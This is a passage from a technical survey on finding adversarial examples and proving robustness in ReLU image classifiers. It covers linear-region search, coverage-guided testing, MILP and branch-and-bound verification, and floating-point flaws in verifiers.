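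Training a network with the penalty that moves walls away from the data can make the search much easier. Fromherz and colleagues also tested a clothing classifier trained this way, with 20 layers of 100 units. On 100 images, their method never ran out of time and returned "unknown" for 7, while GeoCert ran out of time on 50.

### What an interrupted search still proves

If GeoCert stops early, the value of the next item on its list is a proven lower bound on the minimum distortion. The closest adversarial example that PGD or GeoCert has found so far gives an upper bound. In network C, stopping before crossing the first wall would place the minimum distortion between 0.3 and 1.4. A random region search gives only an upper bound, however long it runs.

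Jordan and colleagues tested this with a 300-second limit on a network that distinguishes 1s from 7s and has three hidden layers of 20 units. Neither GeoCert nor the mixed-integer solver finished in time. On the first of five images, GeoCert proved a lower bound of 2.25, compared with 2.0 for the mixed-integer solver and 1.78 for Fast-Lip, a method that quickly computes a single lower bound. On the second image, GeoCert's bound was 1.36, Fast-Lip's was 1.32, and the mixed-integer solver's was 1.0.

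GeoCert had the highest bound on all five images, but the comparison favours it in two ways. With the second shortcut, GeoCert starts from Fast-Lip's bound, so its own bound cannot be lower. The mixed-integer solver tested distances of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so a bound of 2.0 may mean only that it ran out of time before resolving a larger distance.

Fromherz and colleagues also compute lower bounds by processing walls in order of distance. On three clothing classifiers with 2,000 to 3,000 hidden units, their average bounds were about 1.5 to 4 times as large as those of FastLin, another fast bounding method. The largest average was 0.134, so a search in order of distance can prove robustness for networks of this size, but only against small perturbations.

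## Generating test inputs by flipping one neuron

GeoCert and the random region search move between linear regions to find a closer adversarial example. Software testers instead use a similar linear program to generate test inputs that switch particular neurons (their usual word for units) on or off, much as tests of ordinary software try to run every line of code. They check only afterwards whether the network mislabels any of these inputs.

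*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018) introduced these programs and a tool called DeepCover. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) built the programs into a loop that chooses its own starting inputs. Its tool is called DeepConcolic.

### Concolic testing

Concolic testing combines concrete runs of a program with symbolic analysis. The tester runs the program on an input and records the path it takes through the code. The tester then picks a different path, writes it as a set of constraints, and uses a solver to find an input that follows it. Random inputs often miss rare paths, and solving for every path takes too long, so the concrete runs help the tester choose which paths to solve for.

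In a ReLU network, the activation pattern takes the place of the path. There are far too many patterns to cover them all, so testers settle for a coverage criterion, a list of requirements that the test inputs should meet together. DeepConcolic supports several, including these:

- Neuron coverage requires at least one test input that turns each hidden neuron on.
- Sign-sign coverage considers each pair of neurons in adjacent layers. It requires two inputs between which both neurons switch, while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its state.
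- Neuron boundary coverage requires inputs that push each neuron's value above an upper limit or below a lower one.

Sign-sign coverage adapts a rule from avionics software. When a program's decision depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can affect the decision. Here the later neuron is the decision and the neurons in the layer before it are the conditions.

Sun, Huang and Kroening reject neuron coverage as too coarse because a few training images can reach 100% coverage on a network that still has trivial adversarial examples.

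### Solving for one flip

Suppose a neuron in layer k is off at some input, and the tester wants to turn it on. The program keeps every neuron before layer k in its current state, reverses the sign constraint of the chosen neuron, and finds the nearest input that satisfies these constraints. For a sign-sign pair, it reverses the sign constraints of two neurons and also keeps the other neurons in the earlier neuron's layer unchanged.

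The single-region LP requires the label to change while every neuron keeps its state. The flip program instead requires one or two neurons to change state. It doesn't constrain the label, and neurons in later layers may switch in any combination.

A small network from Sun, Huang and Kroening shows how this works. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, with no constants. The neurons in the first layer receive

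a₁ = 4x₁ + x₂, a₂ = −2x₂, a₃ = −x₁ + x₂,

and the first two neurons in the second layer receive

b₁ = 2 relu(a₁) − 7 relu(a₂) + relu(a₃),
b₂ = 3 relu(a₁) + 6 relu(a₂) − 5 relu(a₃).

At the input (0, 1), a₁ and a₃ are on and a₂ is off. The value of b₂ is −2, so it is off. To turn it on, the program first keeps the three earlier signs:

4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, −2x₂ ≤ 0, −x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.

With these signs, b₂ equals 3(4x₁ + x₂) − 5(−x₁ + x₂), which simplifies to 17x₁ − 2x₂. The program therefore adds the constraint 17x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 0 and minimises the max-norm distance from (0, 1). The best move raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount t, which makes b₂ equal to 19t − 2. This reaches zero at t = 2/19, so the solution is about (0.105, 0.895). The test input has to go slightly past this point, because the neuron counts as on only when its value is positive.

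The paper's table of examples includes (0.1, 0.5), which also turns b₂ on but is 0.5 away from (0, 1). The table uses simple numbers for illustration, and according to a footnote, the algorithms can find much better inputs.

The example has no weights for an output layer, so the network has no labels at all. The program doesn't need them.

### Why many flips are infeasible

If we now start from (0, −1) and try to turn on b₁, the program is infeasible. Here a₂ is on while a₁ and a₃ are off, so b₁ equals 14x₂ and is positive only if x₂ is positive. But a₂ stays on only if x₂ is zero or negative.

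Yet b₁ can be on, as it is at (0.7, −0.3), where its value is 0.8. The program cannot find this input because it fixed a₁ as off, and a₁ is on there. Sun, Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Several patterns in the earlier layers may allow the same flip, but a linear program can handle only one of them, so the method has to choose in advance and uses the pattern from the starting input.

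Pairs have a similar problem. From (0, 1), no input switches a₁ off and b₂ on while a₂ and a₃ keep their states, because b₂ would then equal −5a₃, which is never positive. From (0.2, 1), where a₁ and b₂ are both on, the program can switch both off just past (−0.16, 0.64). That satisfies the requirement for the same pair, so the program failed from (0, 1) because of the starting input.

Sun, Huang and Kroening overstate their LP's guarantee when they write that it can return a pair of inputs "as long as one exists". For a given starting input, this is true of sign-sign pairs in the first two hidden layers, because the criterion itself fixes the signs of the other neurons in the first layer. For deeper pairs, the LP also fixes the signs in all the layers before the pair, which the criterion doesn't require, so the guarantee covers only inputs that share those signs.

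### What DeepConcolic does after a failure

DeepConcolic starts with one or more test inputs and a list of unmet requirements. It runs the network on every input and picks the most promising pair of input and requirement. For neuron coverage, this is the pair in which a neuron that is still off has the highest incoming value, after scaling to make layers comparable. DeepConcolic then solves the linear program and adds the solution to the test inputs if it is within a set distance of an image with a known correct label.

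If the program has no valid solution, the tool ranks the candidates again and tries another program. It continues until it exceeds a limit on computation, then records the requirement as failed and moves on. A failure may mean that no input can meet the requirement, or only that the tool never started from an input with suitable earlier signs.

New test inputs can make later flips possible. In the small network, starting from (0, −1), turning on a₁ gives an input just past (0.2, −0.8). With a₁ on, b₁ equals 8x₁ + 16x₂, and the next program turns b₁ on just past (0.67, −0.33). A single program starting from (0, −1) could not reach this state, with both neurons on.

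An infeasible flip shows only that a neuron cannot switch under certain conditions. It is not evidence of robustness, because the label might still change without that switch. A successful flip usually leaves the label unchanged. To find adversarial examples, DeepConcolic compares each new input's label with that of the nearest correctly labelled image.

### A gradient search for larger networks

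Sun, Huang and Kroening say that their LP is not easy to apply to networks with millions of neurons. For these they designed a gradient search for the same requirements. Starting from an image x, it looks for a second input z such that the two together satisfy the requirement:

1. Use FGSM to choose the first z and the first step size ε.
2. Run the network on z. If x and z satisfy the requirement, stop.
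3. Adjust ε by a binary search scheme.
4. If neurons outside the chosen pair have changed in ways the requirement forbids, move z back towards x by subtracting ε times the network's gradient. Otherwise add ε times the gradient to move farther away.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a limited number of steps, then try another image.

The gradient search has no sign constraints, so it can reach a flip that requires several earlier neurons to switch too. But it follows the gradient of the whole network, not the chosen neuron, so it succeeds only if the chosen neuron happens to flip along the way. If it fails, the flip may still be possible, whereas an infeasible LP rules out every input that keeps the signs of the earlier neurons the same.

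The paper reports LP results for MNIST networks and gradient results for a CIFAR-10 network and VGG16, a large ImageNet classifier. These results show that the gradient search can run on networks where the LP is impractical. The paper doesn't compare the two searches on the same network, so it doesn't show which one finds more flips or adversarial examples where both can run.

### Coverage and adversarial examples on MNIST

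Sun, Huang and Kroening used the LP on ten fully connected MNIST networks, each with at least 97% accuracy and between 152 and 378 hidden neurons. They tested sign-sign coverage and three variants that replace one or both switches with a change in value. The table gives the range over the ten networks. The last column is the share of generated pairs in which the two inputs had different labels.

| Change between the two inputs | Requirements met | Adversarial share |
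|---|---|---|
| Both neurons switch | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Only the later neuron switches | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Earlier neuron switches, later one's value at least doubles | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Neither switches, later one's value grows at least fivefold | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

Individual linear programs are often infeasible, but the method met most requirements because it can try the same pair from many images. On the largest network, it still found no suitable inputs for 3,143 of the 23,602 sign-sign pairs. Coverage was lower for pairs in deeper layers, and the three networks with sign-sign coverage below 90% all have five hidden layers. This would be expected if fixing the earlier signs causes many of the failures, since deeper pairs have more earlier signs to fix. The paper recommends starting from a larger set of images when coverage is low.

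Each LP took between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds on a laptop, averaged over 100 runs. Deeper pairs took longer because the LP encodes every layer up to the pair. For the deepest pairs on the largest network, the LP had 1,164 variables and 3,894 constraints. At these speeds, solving one LP for each of that network's 23,602 pairs would take between three and six hours. Considering only the ten largest weights into each later neuron cut the number of pairs covered from 20,459 to 2,806. Across the ten networks, this restriction gave similar coverage and similar shares of adversarial examples.

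The method also worked on a convolutional network with 14,208 hidden neurons, far more than the few hundred that exact solvers could handle at the time. In the two groups of neuron pairs reported for this network, 1.5% and 1.6% of the generated input pairs were adversarial. The shares were 6.8% and 7.6% for a similar network with a tenth as many filters and 1,536 neurons. Sun, Huang and Kroening take this difference as evidence that the extra filters are useful. They consider a network robust if its tests reach high coverage and contain few adversarial examples.

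Shorter steps are another possible explanation. The program stops as soon as the chosen neuron switches, so the new input lies just beyond that neuron's wall. Hanin and Rolnick found that the nearest wall gets closer as a network gains neurons. If the other walls get closer too, the flip programs move the input less on a larger network and change fewer labels, even if its decision boundary is no farther away. We can't tell this apart from greater robustness using the adversarial share alone. The distances are more helpful, and the paper plots the share of adversarial examples within each distance of the original image for several networks.

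### DeepConcolic's results

Sun, Wu and colleagues tested DeepConcolic on one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network, with a time limit of 12 hours. They counted an input as adversarial only if it was within 0.3 of a correctly labelled image in the max norm, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. These are the results with the LP:

| Criterion | MNIST, adversarial share | MNIST, closest | CIFAR-10, adversarial share | CIFAR-10, closest |
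|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.0039 | 0.79% | 0.0039 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.1215 | 0.36% | 0.0039 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 0.0806 | 7.71% | 0.0113 |

The LP found adversarial examples in every setting. The blank entries for sign-sign coverage in the paper's full table are for a version that minimises the number of changed pixels. That version uses a global optimiser instead of an LP and was too slow to run for this criterion.

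In three of the six settings, the closest example changes no pixel by more than one grey level, the smallest change possible in an ordinary image. But on MNIST, the examples from the last two criteria are all more than 20 grey levels from the nearest correctly labelled image. None of them fall within the budget that Bastani and colleagues used.

These percentages are shares of the generated inputs, whereas the success rates in the 2016 study are shares of the original images. With neuron coverage, each run starts from a single image and later inputs can build on earlier ones, so many adversarial examples can come from one image. The figure of 13.93% therefore doesn't mean that about 14% of MNIST images are vulnerable.

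The 0.02% share for sign-sign coverage is also far below the 5.8–18.9% in the earlier paper, although both papers used MNIST. The cause of the gap is unclear because the networks, starting images and choice of neurons all differ. The gap does show that the share depends heavily on the set-up as well as the network.

Sun, Wu and colleagues also compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore, a test generator that follows gradients. They measured neuron coverage, starting each tool from one random image:

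| Images | DeepConcolic with the LP | DeepXplore, three settings |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.60% | 80.77–82.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.98% | 77.56–83.25% |

DeepConcolic reached higher coverage, especially on MNIST, while DeepXplore finished within seconds. Starting from one image favours DeepConcolic because, according to the same paper, the other tools need a larger set of inputs to reach good coverage. DeepXplore also needs several networks to compare, and it changes images differently, such as by altering the lighting or covering part of the picture. The comparison doesn't include the share of DeepXplore's test inputs that were adversarial, so it shows only that linear programs were better at switching on neurons from a single image.

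### Later use and doubts about coverage

*Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020) applies DeepConcolic to vehicle tracking. It suggests using the test results to compare networks and the adversarial examples to retrain them. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) noted that DeepConcolic handled only feed-forward classifiers, although its general approach can often be extended to networks that predict quantities instead of labels.

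Researchers still disagree about whether higher coverage leads to more adversarial examples. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) questions whether it does. Coverage criteria divide the possible inputs into groups, and the aim is to test as many groups as possible. That makes sense if errors are concentrated in some of the groups, but adversarial examples are spread throughout them, so a test from a new group may be no more likely to reveal one than another test from a group already covered.

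In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers on such methods published up to April 2025. In the typical process they describe, a generator repeatedly alters its starting inputs and uses coverage to decide what to try next. The assumption is that higher coverage makes errors more likely to turn up. The open challenges they list include how coverage relates to the goals of testing, whether the methods carry over to other models and tasks, and how to use them in practice.

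## Exact search with integer variables, and when finding nothing is a proof

The single-region LP and the flip programs both fix the states of many units before the solver starts, so an infeasible result may be due only to that choice. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a linear program where some variables must be integers, lets the solver choose the states. Here each integer variable is 1 if its unit is on and 0 if it is off. One such program covers every linear region within the budget.

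### Encoding a ReLU with an on/off variable

Suppose a ReLU receives h and outputs v, and h stays between l and u for every input within the budget. If l is zero or more, the unit is always on and v = h. If u is zero or less, the unit is always off and v = 0. Only a unit with a negative l and a positive u can switch, and only this unit needs an on/off variable q. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use these constraints:

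v ≥ 0, v ≥ h, v ≤ uq, v ≤ h − l(1 − q), q = 0 or 1.

When q is 0, the third inequality forces v to zero, and the second then requires h to be zero or negative. When q is 1, the fourth inequality becomes v ≤ h, so v equals h, and the first requires h to be zero or positive. These are the same two alternatives as in the 2016 study, written in a form that a standard solver accepts. A max-pooling unit gets one on/off variable for each of its inputs, and exactly one of these variables must equal 1.

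In network A, the margin is 1 − 0.5x − 2 relu(x − 0.5) and the search starts at x = 0. With a budget of 1, the ReLU's input can be anywhere from −1.5 to 0.5, so the ReLU needs an on/off variable q. Unlike the single-region LP, the MILP can set q to 1 and reach x = 1, where the margin is −0.5. With a budget of 0.7, the MILP is infeasible, which proves that no adversarial example exists within that budget.

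The solver needs l and u before it starts, and how tight they are matters a great deal. Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to get them. If a unit receives 2v₁ − v₂, its upper bound is 2u₁ − l₂, where u₁ is the upper bound of v₁ and l₂ is the lower bound of v₂. This treats v₁ and v₂ as independent, so the bounds get looser in deeper layers. Solving a linear program for each bound gives tighter values but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for units whose state is still undecided.

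On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, their method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of only those within the budget, the average rose to 58 seconds. When they replaced l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of the two in absolute value, it rose to 4,598 seconds.

### The relaxed LP and its false examples

If q can take any value between 0 and 1, the MILP becomes an ordinary linear program, the relaxed LP. The pair (h, v) can then lie anywhere in a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the triangle for l = −2 and u = 2:

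```
  v
  2 |                        *
    |                  .  /
  1 |            .     /
    |      .        /
  0 |*-----------*
     -2          0           2   h
```

The solid edges are the graph of the ReLU. The dotted edge, v = u(h − l)/(u − l), and the inside of the triangle are combinations of h and v that no ReLU can produce.

Suppose a network has margin 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ − relu(x₁ + x₂), and the search starts at the origin with a budget of 1. The ReLU's input h lies between −2 and 2, so the drawing applies. The relaxed LP finds its lowest margin, −0.5, at the point (1, −1), where h is 0 and the LP sets the output v to 1, on the dotted edge. A real ReLU would output 0 there, giving an actual margin of 0.5, so the LP has returned a false example.

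Splitting the problem into two cases settles whether an adversarial example exists. If the unit is off, the margin is 2.5 − x₁ + x₂. If the unit is on, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁. Neither margin falls below 0.5 within the budget, so there is no adversarial example and the network is robust at this budget.

A relaxed LP doesn't always need splitting. In network C, the margin is 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 4 relu(x₁ − 0.3), so the ReLU raises the margin. Minimising the margin pushes v down onto the solid edges, where the relaxation is exact. With a budget of 1, the relaxed LP gives a lowest margin of 0.2, which proves robustness. The single-region LP alone cannot prove this.

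### Branch and bound

An MILP solver repeats this splitting systematically. It first solves the relaxed LP with no states fixed. If the lowest margin is positive, the search ends. Otherwise, the solver picks an undecided unit, creates one branch with the unit on and another with it off, and solves a relaxed LP in each. Each branch adds a constraint, so its lowest margin cannot fall.

A branch needs no further splitting if its lowest margin is positive, because the relaxed LP includes every real input in that branch. It also needs none if the LP is infeasible, because then no input within the budget has those unit states. Otherwise the splitting continues until every state is fixed. Each branch then contains one linear piece of the network, and its linear program is exact (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*).

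With N undecided units, there can be 2ᴺ of these final branches, so the method is practical only if it discards most branches early. A single relaxed LP can discard thousands of regions together, which GeoCert cannot do because it enters regions one at a time in order of distance.

Modern verifiers often compute a lower bound on the margin without fully solving the LP. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* gets this bound from the dual problem, using one modified backward pass through the network to find a suitable dual point. Branch and bound can also handle networks that aren't piecewise linear, such as those with sigmoid activations. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that branch and bound needs only a way to bound the activation function, whereas the MILP encoding needs the function to be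 piecewise linear.

### Four results that can look like failure

A search can end without an adversarial example in several ways. The table compares each with an infeasible single-region LP.

| Result | What follows | Compared with an infeasible single-region LP |
|---|---|---|
| The MILP is infeasible | No adversarial example within the budget, apart from arithmetic error | The single-region result covers only one activation pattern |
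| The relaxed LP's lowest margin is positive | The same proof | The relaxed LP adds points to the search, while the single-region LP leaves inputs out |
| The relaxed LP's lowest margin is zero or negative | Undecided until the network runs on the point | The single-region result at least rules out the target label in one region |
| The solver reaches its time limit with no example | Nothing about the inputs it hasn't ruled out | The single-region result is final, but only for its region |

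A proof must also cover every wrong label, either by solving a separate program for each or by encoding the highest wrong score in one program.

In the third case, the next step depends on the network's real margin at the returned point. If the margin is zero or below, the point is an adversarial example. For network A with a budget of 1, for instance, the relaxed LP returns x = 1, which is adversarial. If the margin is positive, the point is a false example, but a genuine one may exist elsewhere, so the search has to branch or stop undecided.

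The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) looks for adversarial examples by running the network on the points that give the lower bounds. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) instead runs a gradient attack repeatedly with different settings. Both build on OVAL, a branch-and-bound framework from the 2021 neural-network verification competition, VNN-COMP. The 2022 verifier stops after 1,800 seconds, or earlier if it seems likely to run out of time, so it stopped before the limit on some of the cases it left undecided.

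### Exact search against PGD

Tjeng and colleagues ran their MILP on several MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, testing each network on all 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The table shows the error each method could demonstrate, including images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. "Relaxed-LP training" uses the relaxed LP to bound the worst-case loss and minimises that bound. "Semidefinite training" uses a bound from a different relaxation.

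| Network and training | Budget | Error under PGD | Error under MILP | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, relaxed-LP | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0% |
| The same design and method | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 0% |
| The same design and method | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 0% |
| The same design and method | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21% | 3.00% |
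| MNIST, two layers of 200 units, PGD | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 0% |
| MNIST, one layer of 500 units, semidefinite | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36% | 16.45% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, relaxed-LP | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84% | 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, relaxed-LP | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29% | 0.31% |

The MILP found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for some that PGD missed. On the first four networks, the solver finished every image, so we can calculate how many PGD missed. Among images that the network originally classified correctly, PGD missed about 11% of the vulnerable ones at a budget of 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4. Each network was trained for its own budget, so the training may contribute to the trend.

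Tjeng and colleagues grouped vulnerable MNIST images by their minimum distortion and ran PGD once on each from a random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as this distortion approached the budget. Their explanation is that a nearby adversarial example usually belongs to a larger group within the budget, so more starting points lead to one, but few do when the nearest example is only just inside the budget. Network C behaves similarly at a budget of 1.5, where its nearest example is at 1.4 and PGD with steps of 0.2 never finds one.

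They point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network so that its adversarial examples lie just within the budget. The network would look robust under PGD but still be vulnerable. PGD would do better with more restarts, so the single-start results understate what it can do.

### What the solver can finish

The number of undecided ReLUs predicts solving time better than network size does. The small convolutional MNIST network has 4,804 ReLUs. After relaxed-LP training, 121 of them were undecided on average at a budget of 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. After PGD training, 546 were undecided and the solver took 136 seconds. The residual CIFAR-10 network has 107,496 ReLUs, but only about 1,900 were undecided on average, and the solver took 15 seconds per image.

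On the first of these networks, the solver settled more than 95% of images without branching, because the relaxed bounds were already good enough.

The relaxation does much worse on networks not trained for it. On two ordinary MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 units, the best lower bounds from relaxations and similar methods were less than half the true minimum distortion in the max norm. A network robust to changes of 0.1 might be provably robust only up to 0.05 with these methods.

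We can infer little about an image's robustness from a timeout. On the network with semidefinite training, the solver ran out of time on 1,645 images, but an earlier method designed for this network had already proved 372 of them robust. Tjeng and colleagues also set the network's smallest weights to zero, removing 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second. The test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. The result is a different network, so its proofs don't carry over to the original.

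With a weak solver, exact search can find fewer adversarial examples than PGD. On the small convolutional network at a budget of 0.1, exact search demonstrated an error of 3.50% with the free solver GLPK and 4.38% with the commercial solver Gurobi, compared with 4.11% for PGD. GLPK ran out of time on almost 4% of the images, and exact search is guaranteed to find an adversarial example that exists only if it has time to finish.

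### Gradients that take the surrounding regions into account

Bounds can also help a gradient attack choose its direction. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, enclose the network's output between two parallel linear functions over a small box around the current point. They call the slope of these functions the interval gradient.

Suppose the margin is 1 + 0.1x − 2 relu(x − 0.2), and the search starts at x = 0 with a budget of 1. The ordinary gradient there is 0.1, so PGD lowers x and ends at −1, where the margin is still 0.9. Over the box from −0.5 to 0.5, the ReLU's input ranges from −0.7 to 0.3, and two parallel lines of slope 0.3 enclose its output. The interval gradient of the margin is therefore 0.1 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.5, so the attack that uses it raises x instead. Once x passes 0.2, the ordinary gradient is also negative, and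 PGD can continue to x = 1, where the margin is −0.5.

A small box may miss useful information nearby, while a large one makes the bounds too loose. The attack enlarges the box, up to about half the budget, until the bounds can no longer rule out a wrong label. After several steps with interval gradients, it switches to PGD.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 1,024 MNIST images with a budget of 0.3, using three networks trained to resist PGD:

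| Network | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Interval attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 512 units | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Five layers of 2,048 units | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% |
| Convolutional | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% |

On the first two networks, all the attacks had the same amount of time. The paper reports an average relative gain of 47% over PGD, but that average uses 38% for the second network, which matches the gain over Carlini-Wagner. The gain over PGD is 29%, and using it lowers the average to about 45%.

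They also repeated the restart experiment by Mądry and colleagues on two images. PGD found no adversarial example from 100,000 starting points, while the interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000. They had picked these images because PGD failed on them and the interval attack didn't, so the result gives little evidence of how common such images are. It is still a counterexample to the idea that tightly clustered losses after many PGD restarts mean no worse input exists.

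A failed interval attack still proves nothing, because the attack uses the bounds only to choose where to search.

### Searching the activation patterns near a failed attack

BaB-Attack (Zhang et al., 2022) is closer to an MILP. It first runs PGD many times and keeps a pool of near misses, inputs whose margins are small but still positive. It then runs two searches in parallel.

The first works down the branch-and-bound tree on a graphics processor. It fixes the states of several units at a time and computes a lower bound for each resulting branch. It discards branches with positive bounds and picks the others more often when their bounds are more negative, since these seem more likely to contain an adversarial example. An ordinary MILP solver then searches the most promising branches. To make the solver's MILPs smaller, the attack also fixes units that are in the same state in most of the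 near misses.

The second search starts from one near miss. It frees the units on which the near misses disagree most, fixes the rest to their states at the starting point, and solves a small MILP over the freed units. The search can therefore cross the walls of the freed units. If every unit were fixed, the problem would be a linear program for the near miss's own region.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack only on hard images, meaning images on which AutoAttack and two kinds of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts had found no adversarial example, and a strong verifier could not prove robustness. Both exact-style searches could run for up to an hour per image.

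| Network | Budget | Found by PGD or AutoAttack | Hard images | Found by MILP | Found by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 2,271 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 2,069 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of the 3,200 hard images, and the MILP found them for 56. BaB-Attack was also faster, averaging 167 seconds per success on network B, compared with 2,210 for the MILP. The adaptive boundary attack FAB, run with more steps than usual, found none on any of the six networks.

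These 88 examples add less than 1% to the 13,430 that PGD and AutoAttack had already found. Tjeng and colleagues saw a much larger improvement over PGD, but their networks were different, and the gradient attacks here had far more restarts. It is still unknown whether the other 3,112 hard images have adversarial examples that every method missed.

Most of the gain on network B came from the second search, which looked around near misses. With the first search alone, guided by the verifier's bounds, the attack succeeded on 6 images. Adding the second raised this to 31. The failed PGD runs were therefore useful, because they provided the activation patterns the solver started from.

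Verifiers had improved too. Zhang and colleagues included the two CIFAR-10 networks from the earlier MILP table, on which Tjeng and colleagues had left 36 and 31 images undecided. The gradient attacks and the newer verifier left no hard images on the first network and one on the second. In slides for the same work, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang says that the attack is now part of that verifier, α,β-CROWN.

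Zhang and colleagues recommend running faster attacks first, because BaB-Attack can easily take a few minutes per image. They intend it for networks small enough for a verifier to handle, not for large vision models.

### Networks whose gradients are zero

A binarised network uses only the weights −1 and +1, and each hidden unit outputs the sign of its input instead of a ReLU. These networks need little memory or computation, so they suit phones and other small devices. Within one activation pattern, the network's scores are constant, so the gradient is zero. At a boundary between patterns, the gradient is undefined.

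A single-region search cannot find an adversarial example on such a network, because every input in the starting region has the same scores and therefore the same label. To find one, a search must change at least one unit's state.

Gradient attacks on binarized networks must replace the sign function with a smoother one that equals its input between −1 and 1 and is flat elsewhere. They then follow the gradient of this modified network. In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) plot the scores of a small network as one input changes and find that the modified version can behave very differently from the original.

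An MILP can represent the original network exactly, with one on/off variable per hidden unit, but solving it soon becomes too slow. With two layers of 100 units and a budget of 0.01, the solver finished every image, taking 27 seconds on average. With 200 units per layer, the average was 777 seconds. At larger budgets, most runs reached the time limit. Khalil and colleagues attribute this largely to a weak relaxation, which lets the solver discard few branches.

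Their faster method, IProp, breaks the problem into one small MILP per layer:

1. Work out which states of the last hidden layer would most favour the target label.
2. Keep the units that already have those states, and choose a few others to change.
3. Find states for the layer before that produce as many of these choices as possible. If several solutions are equally good, take the one closest to the current states.
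4. Repeat this back to the first hidden layer, then find a perturbation within the budget that produces as many of that layer's chosen states as possible.
5. Run the network on the result and keep it if it improves the target label's score relative to the original label's.

The method repeats these steps with new choices until it stops improving or runs out of time. It can fail even though it solves each small program exactly, because a layer may have several good solutions and the one the method picks may be impossible to reach from the input within the budget. A failure therefore doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

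In tests on 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, IProp beat a many-step version of FGSM on nearly all the networks and budgets. FGSM improved little after the first 30 seconds, while IProp kept finding stronger attacks. Starting IProp from the result of a five-second FGSM run often made it more successful, so even the substitute gradient had some value. The paper first gives a time limit of 3 minutes for all methods but later an MILP limit of 1,800 seconds, which makes the comparison with the MILP harder to judge.

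### When rounding breaks a proof

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but solvers and networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each calculation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, show that rounding errors can make a verifier certify an image that has an adversarial example within the budget.

They attacked MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. They first darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. Then they used the verifier to find the input within the budget with the lowest margin, and made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to its pixels. At such a small margin, rounding errors in the network can change the label.

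They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, for a total of 320 cases. They succeeded in 82, including 66 on CIFAR-10. The number of successes ranged from 8 to 32 across the five methods, so whether an input is adversarial can depend on the software library or processor.

They built these images to lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used unmodified MNIST images instead. They moved from each image in very small steps, choosing the direction from the network's exact linear function in each region, until the label changed. Then they used an MILP verifier to check whether the network was robust up to the Euclidean distance of that adversarial example. The check should always have failed, but on a normally trained network with 100 hidden units, the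 verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 16%.

Jin and colleagues always tested the distance at which a known example lay, so it doesn't follow that 16% of ordinary certificates are wrong. At a fixed budget, few images have their nearest example so close to the limit. An attacker who can choose the image or the distance can still look for these cases.

Looser bounds can give some protection against rounding errors. In the first study, CROWN, a verifier based on a relaxation, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. This protection is not reliable, since Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN gave a false proof.

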